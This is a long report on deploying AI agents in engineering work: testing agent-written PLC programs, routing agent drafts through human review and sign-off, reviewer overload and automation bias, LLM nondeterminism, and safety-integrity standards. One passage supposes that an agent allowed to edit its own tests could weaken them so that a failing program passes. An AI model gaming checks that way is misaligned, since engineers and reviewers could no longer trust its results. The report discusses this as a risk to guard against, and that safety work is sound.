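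The properties GPT-5.5 had generated for this task contained the same misreading. One required X22 to be true before the gripper opened. The model checker could give X22 any value, so it never encountered the deadlock, and the program satisfied the properties. In the simulated plant, the gripper stayed closed through all 1,600 scans in each of the three test conditions.

Hiding the code from the test writer would not have prevented this. Agents4PLC already derives the properties from the written requirements without access to the program, but the same model produced both the program and the properties from the same sentence.

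Generated properties can also be wrong when the code is right. On 11 of the 100 tasks, the Agents4PLC programs satisfied their generated properties and then completed 37 of 40 cases in the simulated plant. All three failures came from the gripper program. On another 14 tasks, the final programs still violated a property but completed 49 of 53 cases, almost the same proportion. The comparison is rough because the two groups contain different tasks. Even so, an engineer who saw a violation in this system would have had good reason to check the property before changing the code.

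Self-written tests are still useful for finding slips, where the code fails to do what the model intended, but they are much less effective at finding misunderstandings. The refinery setpoint was a slip, which the agent detected because the value was 2,500 instead of the 500 it expected.

Asking another model to write the tests may help, but two models can misread a requirement in the same way. Opus and Sonnet both doubled the demand twice and made the mistake about the operator's break, so agreement between them would have been falsely reassuring. Disagreement is more informative because it gives an engineer a specific difference to investigate, as the welding workshop showed.

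It is safer to take some of the tests from a source other than the agent, such as an engineer, a trusted older program or recordings from the machine. The engineer should write her tests before she sees the agent's code, so that it doesn't influence what she expects. The agent should not have permission to change the tests, because it could weaken them to make a failing program pass. The firm can also keep a few tests hidden for the final check, as Tu and colleagues did with their reference programs and scoring scenarios.

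This need not take long, because the engineer can leave routine tests to the agent and focus on the signals and interlocks where a misunderstanding would matter most. For the gripper, one scenario would have been enough: when the gripper holds the part, the receiver is in place and X22 is false, the gripper must open.

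## Putting the agent's work through existing reviews

An agent's work can pass every automatic check and still be wrong, so a person has to accept it before anyone builds from it. Most firms already have review gates for this. Edwards and colleagues do not set out a full procedure for reviewing agent output, but the usual signatures suggest one. The aluminium pump bracket, with its bolt holes 2 mm out of place, can serve as an example.

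### Three routes to a signature

Suppose the firm has not yet released the bracket's drawing, and the agent has drafted a correction in its work folder. The draft could enter the release process like this:

1. The engineer who gave the agent the task reads the draft, corrects it and submits it under her own name.
2. She attaches a list of differences from the earlier version, the source of every new dimension, and the results of the automatic checks, including any that reached no verdict. She also notes that an agent prepared the draft.
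3. A checker who did not run the agent compares the drawing with the CAD model and the pump, then signs.
4. The engineering approver signs, along with any specialists the firm requires.
5. The PLM software releases the drawing and locks it.

If a drawing made with an agent is released with holes in the wrong place, the engineer who used the agent answers for the content, the checker for missing the error, and the approver for the release. The agent should not count as a signatory. The US Air Force's release form, for example, has separate lines for a draftsman and a checker, so two people normally look at the drawing. If the engineer treated the agent as the draftsman and signed as the checker herself, only one person would have looked at it. She should sign as the author and leave the check to a colleague.

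Once the firm has released the drawing, the same correction needs a change request. The agent can draft the request and list the drawings, purchase orders, stock and delivered pumps that the change affects. The engineer submits it, because the change board needs someone to question. Her evidence should include the searches the agent ran, so that board members can see where it did not look. They could not tell from the list alone that it omitted a spare-parts kit, for example. She should also decide for herself whether the change is major or minor, since a major change labelled as minor would get less scrutiny. Each board member answers for the effects on their own team's work, and the chair for the decision.

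At a critical design review, the agent's work may be just one stress analysis in a large package. The analyst signs and presents the report, and brings the simulation's input file, the requirement behind each load, and a hand calculation of the largest stress. She has to be able to explain the analysis without asking the agent. Board members record their objections, and the official with decision authority signs once these are settled. A board that sees hundreds of results in a few days can't rework each one, so an error the analyst missed will probably get through.

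At every gate, a person answers for the agent's errors as if she had made them. *Educating the Agentic Engineer* (Alenezi, 2026) calls the engineer's new role "editor-of-record", still ethically and legally accountable for the outcome. It cites older automation research to warn that supervising can take more skill than doing the routine work, because the supervisor has to step in when the automation fails in unfamiliar ways. The paper is conceptual and presents no original data. A signature settles who is responsible inside the firm, but contracts and the law decide who pays a customer for damage. The signature helps to find errors only if the person signing has time to check the work and the authority to reject it.

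### The argument for keeping the same gates

An engineering manager at a large defence contractor told Edwards and colleagues, "We use the same checkpoints for AI decisions as we do for human decisions." The firm approves any work that passes its logic reviews. This approach is easy to introduce because the firm needs no new committee and its engineers already know the reviews. The chief technology officer of AllSpice said that hardware teams still check designs with their existing process and do not rely on the tool completely.

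A NASA engineer would also keep the preliminary design, critical design and test readiness reviews, because "nothing about AI suggests abandoning them." But the engineer thought NASA might have to add automated AI review and more frequent human review as teams develop complex systems faster. Edwards and colleagues suggest that firms may need dedicated checkpoints for AI output as its volume grows.

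None of these interviewees reported how many agent errors their gates had caught or missed. Barnes and colleagues found the same gap in software delivery, where safety depends on the approvals around the agent. They call this approval layer an "unexamined single point of trust", but they did not measure how well it works either.

The claim that existing gates are enough rests on four premises:

- Reviews catch enough human errors.
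- Agents make errors similar enough for the same reviews to catch them.
- Review capacity keeps pace with the agents' output.
- Reviewers examine an agent's work as attentively as a colleague's.

### What reviews catch and what they miss

NASA also said in the interviews that it has rigorous systems for catching human mistakes before a spacecraft reaches orbit. These systems surely catch many mistakes, but the interviews include no catch rate. Errors can also remain in expert work after publication. *Large Language Models and their Awareness of Mechanics and Spatial Geometry* (2026) tests whether language models can build simulations of mechanical systems. The best proprietary model uncovered about as many human errors in the benchmark's task definitions and reference solutions as it made itself on the first two levels of tasks.

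A firm can use its own records to roughly estimate the share of errors its reviews catch. Suppose reviewers found 45 drawing errors last year, and the workshop or customers later found another five. Reviews caught at most 45 of 50, or 90%, because there may be other errors that nobody has found yet. Without this estimate, a firm can't tell whether its reviews work well enough for people's drawings, let alone an agent's.

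Many of an agent's errors would be familiar to a reviewer. *Toward Engineering AGI* (2025) sorted the failures of three language models on engineering design tasks into categories that include missing domain knowledge, violated constraints and wrong arithmetic. Engineers make these mistakes too, so reviewers who check for them in people's work should also find some of them in an agent's.

Agents can, however, make a different mix of errors than people do. *Human-Written vs. AI-Generated Code* (Cotroneo, Improta and Liguori, 2025) compared programs by human developers with programs from three language models. The models' code was generally simpler and more repetitive but contained more high-risk security vulnerabilities, while the human code had more maintainability problems. A reviewer who has learned to slow down at complicated passages might therefore read simple but unsafe code too quickly.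 The models tested are now old, so current ones may make different errors.

Errors in simulations are often harder to see. In the mechanics benchmark, the eight best open-weight models failed to produce a working simulation on 9.9% of tasks. On another 17.1%, the simulation ran but contained physical errors that were hard to detect. Nearly two-thirds of the failures therefore produced no error message. Design reviewers who see only the resulting plots would have little chance of finding these errors.

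An agent may also repeat one misunderstanding in every drawing it prepares, as Claude did with the doubled factory demand. Two human drafters are less likely to share a mistake. Once a reviewer recognises a repeated error, the firm can search for it in everything the agent has produced, but until then all the affected drawings may pass. The second premise is therefore only partly true, and least so for errors that leave a tidy, plausible result.

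### When output grows faster than review

The most detailed evidence on review capacity comes from a software company. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 of the company's developers from January 2024 to April 2026. Developers propose each change as a pull request, which colleagues can examine before it is merged into the product. In June 2025, the chief technology officer told staff to use AI to double the number of merged pull requests per engineer within a year. The company paid for AI coding tools without limiting their use.

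Pull requests per active developer rose 2.09-fold, from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. After allowing for changes that affected everyone in the company, He and colleagues estimate that AI raised the number about 1.46-fold.

Total volume grew 3.1 times, while the number of people acting as reviewers grew only 1.5 times. Each reviewer therefore had about twice as many pull requests to handle. Review changed as follows:

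| Share of pull requests with | Before the increase | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
| Human approval without a comment | about 50% | about 50% |
| Automated AI review | about 19% | about 84% |

The share of changes that no person reviewed rose from 11% to 32% while the total number of changes grew to 3.1 times its earlier level, so the number that no person reviewed grew roughly ninefold. The median reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month but approved about twice as many without a comment. Some of those silent approvals may have followed a careful reading, so they are weaker evidence of inattention than the missing reviews.

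The company's quality measures stayed steady. The share of pull requests that undid an earlier change did not rise. In the week after an AI-authored change, the developer who submitted it was 5.3 percentage points more likely to submit a bug fix than after other changes, but also 4.8 points more likely to submit a new feature, probably because they were busier. He and colleagues conclude that quality did not suddenly drop, but they cannot rule out slower damage. These measures miss undiscovered defects and code that has become harder to maintain.

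Among changes by the same author in the same month, AI-authored changes were no less likely to get a human review than the others, so the thinner review probably affected human-written code too. An engineering firm could have the same problem if checking an agent's drawings leaves less time to check people's drawings.

*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports a milder change in a wider sample of 224 organisations that develop AI or run notable AI projects. The review rate for pull requests with no detectable AI use stayed at about 80%. The rate for AI-written ones was typically 8.1 percentage points lower, but the gap disappeared when the researchers weighted the data by contributor, so it may depend on who uses AI rather than on how reviewers treat the code. Comments per thousand lines fell for both kinds. Organisations can evidently avoid a large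 drop in review coverage, but a drop in comments per line seems more common.

Evidence from software teams can show what happens to reviewers' limited attention when a firm rewards output and has an easy way round human review, but not how many wrong drawings would get through. A manufacturer's release procedure may require a signature on every drawing, so extra drawings would create a queue or lead reviewers to sign without reading much. Software teams can undo a bad change, whereas the workshop may cut metal before anyone notices a bad dimension. He and colleagues also studied only one company, which had generous tool budgets and a public target for output. An engineering firm without such a target might put less pressure on its reviewers.

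### How attentively people check an AI's work

Automation bias is the tendency to rely too heavily on automated output and discount evidence against it. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of research on clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms while seeing suggestions they believed came from an AI system. To build trust, the first ten suggestions were correct, but 12 of the other 40 were wrong. When the suggestions were wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists, and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones.

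The researchers only simulated the AI system, and users might soon stop trusting a real product that was wrong so often. But an agent that is usually right gains reviewers' trust between mistakes. If 4% of its changes are wrong, a reviewer sees an average of 24 correct ones before each error.

The effort needed to check an AI's work also affects whether people catch its mistakes. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment with 2,784 people, who were less likely to correct a wrong AI suggestion if correcting it took extra work. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a paper on medical education, reports that people defer to an AI more when its output is harder to verify. It also reports that explanations from the AI do not reliably help and sometimes increase trust in wrong advice. For a bracket drawing, a link to the mating hole pattern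 would probably help the checker catch an error more than a paragraph explaining why the new dimension is right.

Other evidence about experts is more reassuring. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Five of the nine recruited online workers who had no stake in the task. When experts did tasks similar to their usual work, the bias was much weaker or absent. An engineer who signs a drawing has both expertise and a stake in the result. But Dratsch's radiologists were also experts doing familiar work, and they still showed automation bias, so expertise alone is not reliable protection. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* also cites a randomised trial in which physicians who used a language model showed automation bias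 in their diagnoses.

Software reviewers seem to scrutinize AI code when they do review it. The title of one eye-tracking study of developers, *Same Scrutiny, More Time* (2026), summarizes its result. At the company that He and colleagues studied, AI-authored changes drew about 9% more human comments after the mandate than comparable changes and took about 20% longer from first review to merging. *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (2026) found that human reviewers exchanged 11.8% more rounds of comments on AI-generated code than on human-written code.

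None of these studies tested engineers checking drawings or stress calculations. Together they suggest that checkers can stay attentive when they have enough time and the result is easy to verify. The same checkers may become much less attentive when the queue grows, so the third and fourth premises are hard to separate.

### A week with 100 changes and a week with 300

A small calculation shows how volume and attention combine. All the numbers are invented. If agents and engineers submit *N* changes a week, a fraction *e* of them are wrong and reviewers catch a fraction *c* of the errors, the number of errors that escape is

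E = N × e × (1 − c)

Suppose reviewers have 50 hours a week. If the number of changes they review each week rises from 100 to 300, the time they can spend on each falls from 30 minutes to 10, and the share of errors they catch might fall from 90% to 75%.

| Situation | Changes | Wrong (4%) | Caught | Errors that escape |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the agent | 100 | 4 | 90% | 0.4 |
| More changes, same attention | 300 | 12 | 90% | 1.2 |
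| More changes, less attention | 300 | 12 | 75% | 3 |

Escaped errors rise by a factor of 7.5, from about two every five weeks to three a week. Volume triples, and reduced attention raises the risk of an escaped error per change from 0.4% to 1%, a factor of 2.5. The error rate before review stays at 4% throughout, so the agent is no less accurate than the people it helps.

Reviewers would have to catch 96.7% of the errors, in a third of the time per change, to get back to 0.4 escaped errors with 300 changes. If they still caught 75%, the error rate before review would have to fall from 4% to about 0.5%. Better automatic checks could provide part of that reduction. The fall in the catch rate from 90% to 75% is the least well-supported number here, because He and colleagues measured how often people reviewed changes and not how many errors they caught, so a firm has to measure its own catch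 rate.

### Remedies and what they cost

A cap on the volume of changes directly addresses reviewer overload. In the example, reviewers have 50 hours a week and each review takes 30 minutes, so they can check 100 changes a week. The software would stop starting new agent jobs when the queue reached that limit. The firm then gains only the drafting time the agent saves, unless it trains more checkers. He and colleagues advise companies to set targets for the coverage and depth of review as well as for output, and to decide in advance which changes can skip human review.

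Capping review hours is better than capping the number of changes, because a limit on the number encourages larger changes. At the software company, AI-authored pull requests contained about 56% more changed lines than comparable ones. Smaller changes are easier to check. A checker can quickly verify one moved hole pattern, but has to recheck every dimension if the agent has redrawn the whole sheet. Smaller changes also create more paperwork and can separate edits that belong together. Changes to the bracket's holes and the pump's holes should still go to the same reviewer at the same time.

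The automated AI review suggested by the NASA engineer could remove some errors before a person looks, but the evidence from software is mixed. In *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review*, developers adopted 16.6% of code suggestions from AI reviewers and 56.5% of those from people. Adopted AI suggestions also came with larger increases in the code's size and complexity. Someone has to sort through the unhelpful suggestions, so an AI reviewer can add to the workload it was supposed to reduce. More frequent human review finds errors before other work depends on them, but it takes up more of the reviewers' limited time.

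A firm can use seeded errors to check whether its reviewers are still attentive. It plants known mistakes in copies of drawings, mixes the copies into the normal queue and counts how many of the mistakes the checkers find. *When AI Is Wrong on Purpose* (2026) describes a similar method in teaching, where software put small, realistic bugs into AI-written code and gave students feedback. The deployment covered 2,636 sessions, which shows that the method is practical at scale, at least in a classroom.

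A firm needs to plant many errors to get a useful estimate of the share its checkers catch. If they find 15 of 20, the measured rate is 75%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 51% to 91%, which is too wide to distinguish good reviewing from poor. If they find 75 of 100, the interval narrows to about 65% to 83%. Each planted error uses review time and may annoy the checkers. It could also reach the workshop, so the PLM software must block the release of every copy that contains one. The planted errors should resemble the agent's own mistakes, or the measured rate will be a poor guide to how often checkers catch those mistakes.

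To catch silent errors in calculations, the firm can ask an engineer to work out the most important value by hand before she sees the agent's answer, just as she should write her tests before she sees its code. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), an experiment comparing the US Military Academy with the general public, gives some support for this order. Participants made their own identification before seeing AI advice, and they switched to wrong advice in 9.0% of cases in one group and 3.9% in the other. The radiologists went wrong far more often, but the tasks are too different to credit the order alone. The experiment also couldn't test whether people overlook a problem that the AI fails to mention.

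*Large Language Models and their Awareness of Mechanics and Spatial Geometry* suggests comparing independently generated simulation models. This takes less of an engineer's time than a hand calculation but misses any misunderstanding the models share. A hand calculation can cover only a few values, so the firm should reserve it for those where an error would matter most.

The same reasoning leads to sampling by consequence, where reviewers examine every serious change fully and only a random sample of the rest. Suppose 60 of the 300 weekly changes are serious. At 30 minutes each, they take 30 of the 50 hours. The other 20 hours are enough for 40 of the 240 minor changes. If a 30-minute review catches 90% of errors and a ten-minute review 75%, the results are as follows:

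| | Ten minutes for every change | Sorted by consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Serious errors that escape each week | 0.6 | 0.24 |
| Minor errors that escape each week | 2.4 | 8.2 |

Serious errors fall by more than half, but total escapes rise from 3 to about 8.4. That trade is worthwhile if minor errors are things like misspelt notes, but not if they can scrap a batch. A person or a fixed rule should sort the changes, because an agent that misunderstood a change could also misjudge its importance. If the release procedure or a customer's contract requires a full check of every drawing, the firm would have to get that requirement changed before it could sample. The manager who approves the sampling rule should answer for errors in unchecked drawings, since no checker had the chance to find them.

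## Why machine control requires deterministic behaviour

Design reviews work because a drawing can wait until someone has signed it, but a PLC with a 10-millisecond cycle sets its outputs 100 times a second, so nobody can approve each one before the machine acts on it. Engineers have to trust the controller beforehand, which is why they usually require it to be deterministic. They use that word for several different requirements, and a language model comes closer to meeting some of them than others.

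### Three meanings of "deterministic"

**Repeatability** means that the same input and internal state always give the same output. Several people interviewed by Edwards and colleagues had this property in mind. The head of manufacturing at an American defence technology company said that automation had always been deterministic, so controlling the inputs was enough to control the outputs, but that AI breaks this rule. A leader at the design-software vendor PTC called the conflict between engineers' expectations and probabilistic models one of the hardest technical challenges. An Autodesk engineer described a partial remedy, which is storing safety-related facts in a knowledge graph (a database of linked facts) and having the software retrieve them the same way every time.

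**Bounded response time** means that the answer always arrives within a known maximum time. A machine depends on this as much as on repeatability, but none of the interviewees quoted in the study mentions it. Most of them were talking about design and office software, where a slow answer is only annoying.

**Traceability** means that an engineer can follow a failure back to its cause. An engineer at a defence robotics company said that the software it runs today is deterministic, so after a malfunction, an engineer can replay the recorded data and find the line of code responsible. This is much harder with "black-box AI".

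A system can meet one of these demands and fail another:

| System | Repeatable | Known maximum time | Traceable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short PLC interlock | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Scheduling program that searches until it finds the best plan | Yes | No | Yes |
| Trained image classifier with fixed weights on its own computer | Usually | Yes, if engineers design for it | Only in part |
| Language model on a shared server, with every call logged | No | No | To the call, but not to the model's reason for it |

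Logging can provide some traceability even when the model's behaviour is not repeatable. If the log holds the model's actual output, an engineer can replay the resulting tool calls without running the model again. She can see, for example, which call stopped a conveyor, but she may never learn why the model made that call.

### The PLC cycle and a two-second answer

At the start of each cycle, a PLC copies its sensor readings into memory so they can't change while the program runs. It sends the results to the motors and valves only at the end. A separate timer, called a watchdog, puts the controller into a fault state if a cycle takes too long.

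On a conveyor moving at 1 metre a second, a part travels 1 centimetre during one 10-millisecond PLC cycle. If the part reaches a sensor just after the PLC has read it, the PLC detects the part only on the next cycle, so the part may travel almost 2 centimetres before the output changes. Delays in the sensor and the valve add to this distance. If a language model takes 2 seconds to respond, the part travels 2 metres in that time.

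A constant delay would be manageable, because an engineer could put the sensor 2 metres further upstream. A varying delay is much harder to design for, and a model's response time varies with the length of its answer, the load on the server and the network. If the answer takes between 1 and 4 seconds, the part could be anywhere along a 3-metre stretch when the command arrives. A good average response time isn't enough either, because on a line that handles 60 parts a minute, a model that answers in time for 99% of them is late for 36 parts an hour.

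The maximum time also determines how far people must stay from a machine. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Guided Safety Agent for Edge Robotics with an ISO-Compliant Perception-Compute-Control Architecture*, use this condition for a robot that shares its workspace with people:

d ≥ v × T + b

Here *d* is the distance between person and robot, *v* is the highest speed at which they could approach each other, and *T* is the longest time the system needs to detect the person and react. The margin *b* allows for braking, and Huang and colleagues suggest setting it to 1.5 times the robot's maximum braking distance. Suppose *v* is 2 metres a second and *b* is 0.3 metres. If *T* is 0.1 seconds, the robot needs 0.5 metres of clearance. If *T* is 2 seconds, it needs 4.3 metres, which is more than many workstations have. If *T* is unknown, no distance can be guaranteed safe.

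Some processes change far more slowly. A tank that takes an hour to heat up hardly changes temperature in 2 seconds. In *Large Language Models in the Loop*, a survey of language models in control systems, Du and Chan (2026) conclude that the models are too slow for the fastest control loops, which need a response in under a millisecond. They think the models could be used for decisions made every few seconds or minutes, such as choosing a new target value. Timing alone therefore rules out language models for conveyor control, but not for every decision about a plant.

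### Why the same question gets different answers

A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word. It gives each possible next token a score *z*, and software called a decoder turns the scores into probabilities:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

In this formula, *T* is the temperature, a setting that controls how much probability goes to the lower-scoring tokens. The decoder then picks a token at random according to these probabilities, which engineers call sampling. Hydari and Iqbal (2026), in *The Token Not Taken*, give the example of a customer-service agent choosing among four actions with scores of 2.5, 1.35, 1.0 and −1.0:

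| Temperature | Look up the order | Escalate the case | Ask a question | Deny the request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 86.9% | 8.7% | 4.3% | 0.1% |
| 1.0 | 63.7% | 20.2% | 14.2% | 1.9% |
| 2.0 | 45.3% | 25.5% | 21.4% | 7.9% |

In 36% of runs at a temperature of 1, the agent does something other than look up the order. A different token may only change the wording of a chatbot's reply, but it can change an agent's tool call, which changes the information the agent receives and every later step.

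Sampling is easy to control in principle. The random numbers come from an algorithm, so the same starting value, or seed, produces the same draws. An engineer can also set the temperature to zero, which normally makes the decoder take the highest-scoring token every time. This method, called greedy decoding, involves no random draw.

Greedy decoding can still give different answers because computers round their results, which can make a sum depend on the order of addition. Suppose a computer keeps only three digits. It calculates 100 + 0.4 as 100, and adding another 0.4 leaves 100. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, and 100 + 0.8 rounds to 101.

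A server usually processes several users' requests together as a batch, and its graphics processors add numbers in an order that can depend on the batch size. The token scores for one user's request may therefore shift slightly with how many other people are using the server. If two tokens have almost equal scores, that shift can change which one ranks highest.

An agent's input also changes between runs. Besides the question, the model receives instructions, retrieved documents, earlier tool results and perhaps the time of day. A maintenance agent that gets the same question an hour later will read newer vibration data. Hydari and Iqbal point out that fixing the random seed does not stop a database row or a web page from changing.

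Finally, the vendor may update the model. A firm that runs its own copy can keep one version for years, but a customer of a hosted service may have to switch versions when the vendor withdraws the old one. Neither a changed input nor a new model strictly breaks repeatability, which only requires that the same model give the same output for the same input. But an operator who sees only the question and the answer can't tell these changes from a real failure of repeatability.

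### Repeatable answers at a price

Recent experiments show that batching can change a model's output. *Same Patient, Different Order* (2026), a study of clinical agents, found that greedy decoding was exactly repeatable when the server had no other work. With other requests running, 4 of 12 test conditions produced more than one answer in 20 attempts. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) ran one prompt in five batch settings. From the 58th token onwards, the answer from a batch of eight differed from the one the model gave when it ran the prompt alone. The answers from larger batches matched the one it gave alone. A test of one prompt can't show how common the effect is.

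*Revealing what benchmark scores hide* (2026) tested four models twice on 6,596 wordings of 902 school mathematics problems, with greedy decoding and identical settings. Between 1.2% and 2.3% of the outcomes changed from one run to the next. The changes went about equally in both directions, so the models' average accuracy stayed much the same, and comparing only the averages would not have revealed them.

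The graphics processor itself isn't behaving randomly. In a test in Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, one matrix multiplication repeated 1,000 times on a graphics processor gave identical bits each time. In a passage quoted by Willison (2025) on his blog, it attributes the variation mainly to unpredictable changes in server load, which change the batch size. The laboratory wrote replacement routines that add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. According to *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026), these gave bit-identical output in 1,000 repeated runs, with an overhead of about 61.5%. Another team later cut this to about 34%.

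Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-42*, measured how much requiring repeatable output slows a busy server. With 11 requests running normally, the server produced 931 tokens a second. When one of the 11 needed repeatable output, all of them had to use slower routines, and the rate fell to about 415. The team's method lets the server generate tokens at full speed, recalculates them in a fixed order, and goes back to the last matching token if the results differ. More than half of requests needed no correction.

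Such corrections matter because small differences grow. Gond and colleagues compared answers generated alone with answers generated under load. The first few hundred tokens were typically identical. After the first mismatch, most answers had almost nothing in common, because each token becomes part of the input for the next.

*Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* calls exact repeatability a tractable engineering problem, and these results support that, but repeatability is easy to lose. *Vosti* (2026) explains that the scheduler and the memory cache must behave consistently, as well as the arithmetic routines. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* found that changing the number or version of the graphics processors can alter the answers. *Deterministic LLM Inference Across GPU Kernels* (2026) points out that two programs can give different answers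 from each other even when each is perfectly repeatable. A factory that wanted repeatable answers for ten years would have to preserve the model, software and hardware together, or repeat its tests whenever one of them changed.

### Why a repeatable answer can still be wrong

The PLC program that let a motor run with its guard open was deterministic, so the same button presses and guard signal produced the same dangerous behaviour every time. This repeatability helped the model checker find the error but did not prevent it.

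Repeatability has limited value in a language model because a plant rarely produces exactly the same input twice. If a repeatable model correctly recommends stopping a pump when the bearing temperature is 90.0 °C, it will do so again when given the same prompt. The engineer can't infer from this what it will recommend at 90.1 °C, or when a new alarm message appears in the prompt. With a PLC rule that stops the pump above 85 °C, an engineer can read one line and see that it covers every higher temperature.

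Deterministic behaviour can make an error worse by repeating it exactly. If a firm installs the same frozen model on 50 machines, an input that causes an error on one will cause the same error on all 50. A second copy of the model, added as a check, would not catch the error because it would produce the same output.

Repeatability still helps engineers maintain an agent, because it lets them reproduce a fault, change an instruction and confirm that the change made the difference. The argument against giving a language model control of a press therefore rests partly on the variation in its answers and partly on how much evidence anyone can gather that those answers are right.

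### Safety functions and failure bands

A safety function is a control function whose failure would raise the risk of injury. One example is stopping a press when someone reaches into it. Engineers distinguish a safe failure, where the press stops when it doesn't need to, from a dangerous failure, where it would keep running when it should stop.

IEC 61508, the general international standard for safety-related control systems, sorts safety functions into four safety integrity levels (SILs). For functions that work continuously or more than once a year, the standard limits the average rate of dangerous failures:

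| Level | Dangerous failures per hour | Average time between them |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1 in 1 million to 1 in 100,000 | 11 to 114 years |
| SIL 2 | 1 in 10 million to 1 in 1 million | 114 to 1,140 years |
| SIL 3 | 1 in 100 million to 1 in 10 million | 1,140 to 11,400 years |
| SIL 4 | 1 in 1 billion to 1 in 100 million | 11,400 to 114,000 years |

These times describe a failure rate across many machines, since no press runs for 1,000 years. If 1,000 machines each average one dangerous failure per million hours, together they will have about nine a year. Machine builders often work with two related standards, IEC 62061 and ISO 13849. ISO 13849 uses performance levels, and its level d covers the same range of failure rates as SIL 2.

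For functions needed once a year or less, IEC 61508 instead limits the probability of failure when needed to below 1 in 10 for SIL 1 and below 1 in 100 for SIL 2. The limit is ten times stricter at each further level.

Engineers can estimate how often a relay will fail from records of similar relays, then add a second relay and automatic tests to reduce the risk. Software faults are present from the start, rather than caused by wear, and appear when a particular input triggers them. IEC 61508 therefore prescribes methods for specifying, writing, reviewing and testing software, which become stricter at higher safety integrity levels. These methods work best on a small program, where a reviewer can connect each requirement to the lines that implement it. Nobody can do that with the billions of learned parameters in a language model, so a firm might try to rely on testing alone.

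### What failure-free testing can prove

Suppose a system fails in a fraction *p* of independent trials. The probability that it passes *n* trials without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To be 95% confident about *p*, the engineer looks for the value that would produce a clean record only 5% of the time:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = −2.996. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is almost exactly −*p*, so

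p ≈ 3 / n

After 300 failure-free trials, an engineer can be 95% confident that a system fails less than about 1% of the time, but she can't conclude that it never fails.

The same reasoning works for hours of operation. If dangerous failures occur at a constant rate *r* per hour, the probability of having none in *t* hours is exp(−*rt*). Setting this to 0.05 gives *t* ≈ 3/*r*. Showing a rate below one per million hours, the boundary between SIL 1 and SIL 2, therefore takes about 3 million failure-free hours, or 342 years for one machine running day and night. The boundary between SIL 2 and SIL 3 requires ten times as many hours.

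By testing 100 machines at once, a firm could complete the required 3 million hours in about three and a half years, if all the machines ran the same version under conditions like those in later use. A single dangerous failure would raise the requirement to about 4.7 million hours. A model update would normally restart the count, because the earlier hours were run on a different system. In simulation, 1,000 plants could accumulate 3 million hours in about four months, but the result would apply only to the simulated plants, which may leave out a condition that causes failures in real ones.

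Testing looks more practical for a function that is rarely needed. Three hundred well-chosen emergencies would be enough to show a failure probability below 1 in 100, and a team could stage them in a few weeks. But the trials have to resemble the emergencies that will actually happen, and the engineers who design them may overlook an unusual situation that the system cannot handle.

The same calculation applies to conventional safety controllers, but manufacturers do not test them for 342 years. Engineers instead combine shorter tests with component records, redundancy and a program they can review line by line. Traceability is therefore useful for more than investigating accidents, because it provides evidence that testing cannot. A language model provides much less of this evidence.

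### Binding law and official advice

European law does not contain a general rule that machine controllers must be deterministic. It sets requirements for safety and leaves open how a manufacturer meets them. The main documents differ a good deal in their force:

| Document | Status | Date |
|---|---|---|
| EU Machinery Regulation (2023/1230) | Binding law | Applies from 20 January 2027 |
| High-risk duties in the EU AI Act | Binding law, postponed | 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 |
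| ISO/IEC TR 5469, on functional safety and AI | Technical report without requirements | Published in 2024 |
| *Principles for the secure integration of artificial intelligence in operational technology* | Advice from government agencies | Published in December 2025 |

The Machinery Regulation replaces an older directive that applies until January 2027. It allows learned software in safety functions but treats it as a special risk, and it requires an independent body to assess safety components with "self-evolving behaviour" based on machine learning. Manufacturers may dispute whether this phrase covers a network that stops learning before it leaves the factory. The regulation also makes one kind of traceability a legal requirement. Software that performs safety functions must record data on its safety-related decisions and keep the data for a year.

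The AI Act requires measures such as risk management, logging and human oversight for high-risk systems. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that an amending law postponed these requirements from 27 July 2026. There are two new dates, and the later one is for AI in products that other EU laws already regulate. A machine builder has to read both the amended act and the Machinery Regulation to find out which requirements apply to a particular component.

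Standards such as IEC 61508 are voluntary unless a law or contract requires them, though following a recognised standard is often the simplest way to show that a machine is safe. ISO/IEC TR 5469 distinguishes between AI that makes decisions within a safety function, AI that engineers use only while developing one, and AI kept separate so that it cannot interfere with the safety function. ISO and IEC have been developing ISO/IEC TS 22440 to turn that report's discussion into requirements.

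CISA, ASD's ACSC and partner agencies in several countries take the firmest position on language models. Their joint guidance advises against using these models for safety decisions, while the EU laws leave a route to approval. The guidance is not legally binding, but a plant operator who ignored it might find that decision hard to defend after an accident.

### Variable plants, learned cameras and "a 1997 company"

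One objection to requiring deterministic control is that plants themselves are not deterministic. Bearings wear, and a pneumatic gripper may close more slowly on a cold morning. Controllers already measure and correct for these changes, so a little variation in the controller might seem harmless.

One reason machine control requires deterministic behaviour is that it makes faults easier to diagnose. If a part falls from the gripper and the controller is repeatable, the engineer can confirm that the command was right and then inspect the gripper. If the controller also varies, the fault could lie in either the controller or the gripper, and she may be unable to reproduce it. Engineers can also measure how much a gripper varies and allow for it in the design.

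Du and Chan give the objection a mathematical form. They write the value chosen by the model as the ideal value plus an error *δ*, and assume a limit on how often large errors occur:

P(|δ| > ε) ≤ β(ε)

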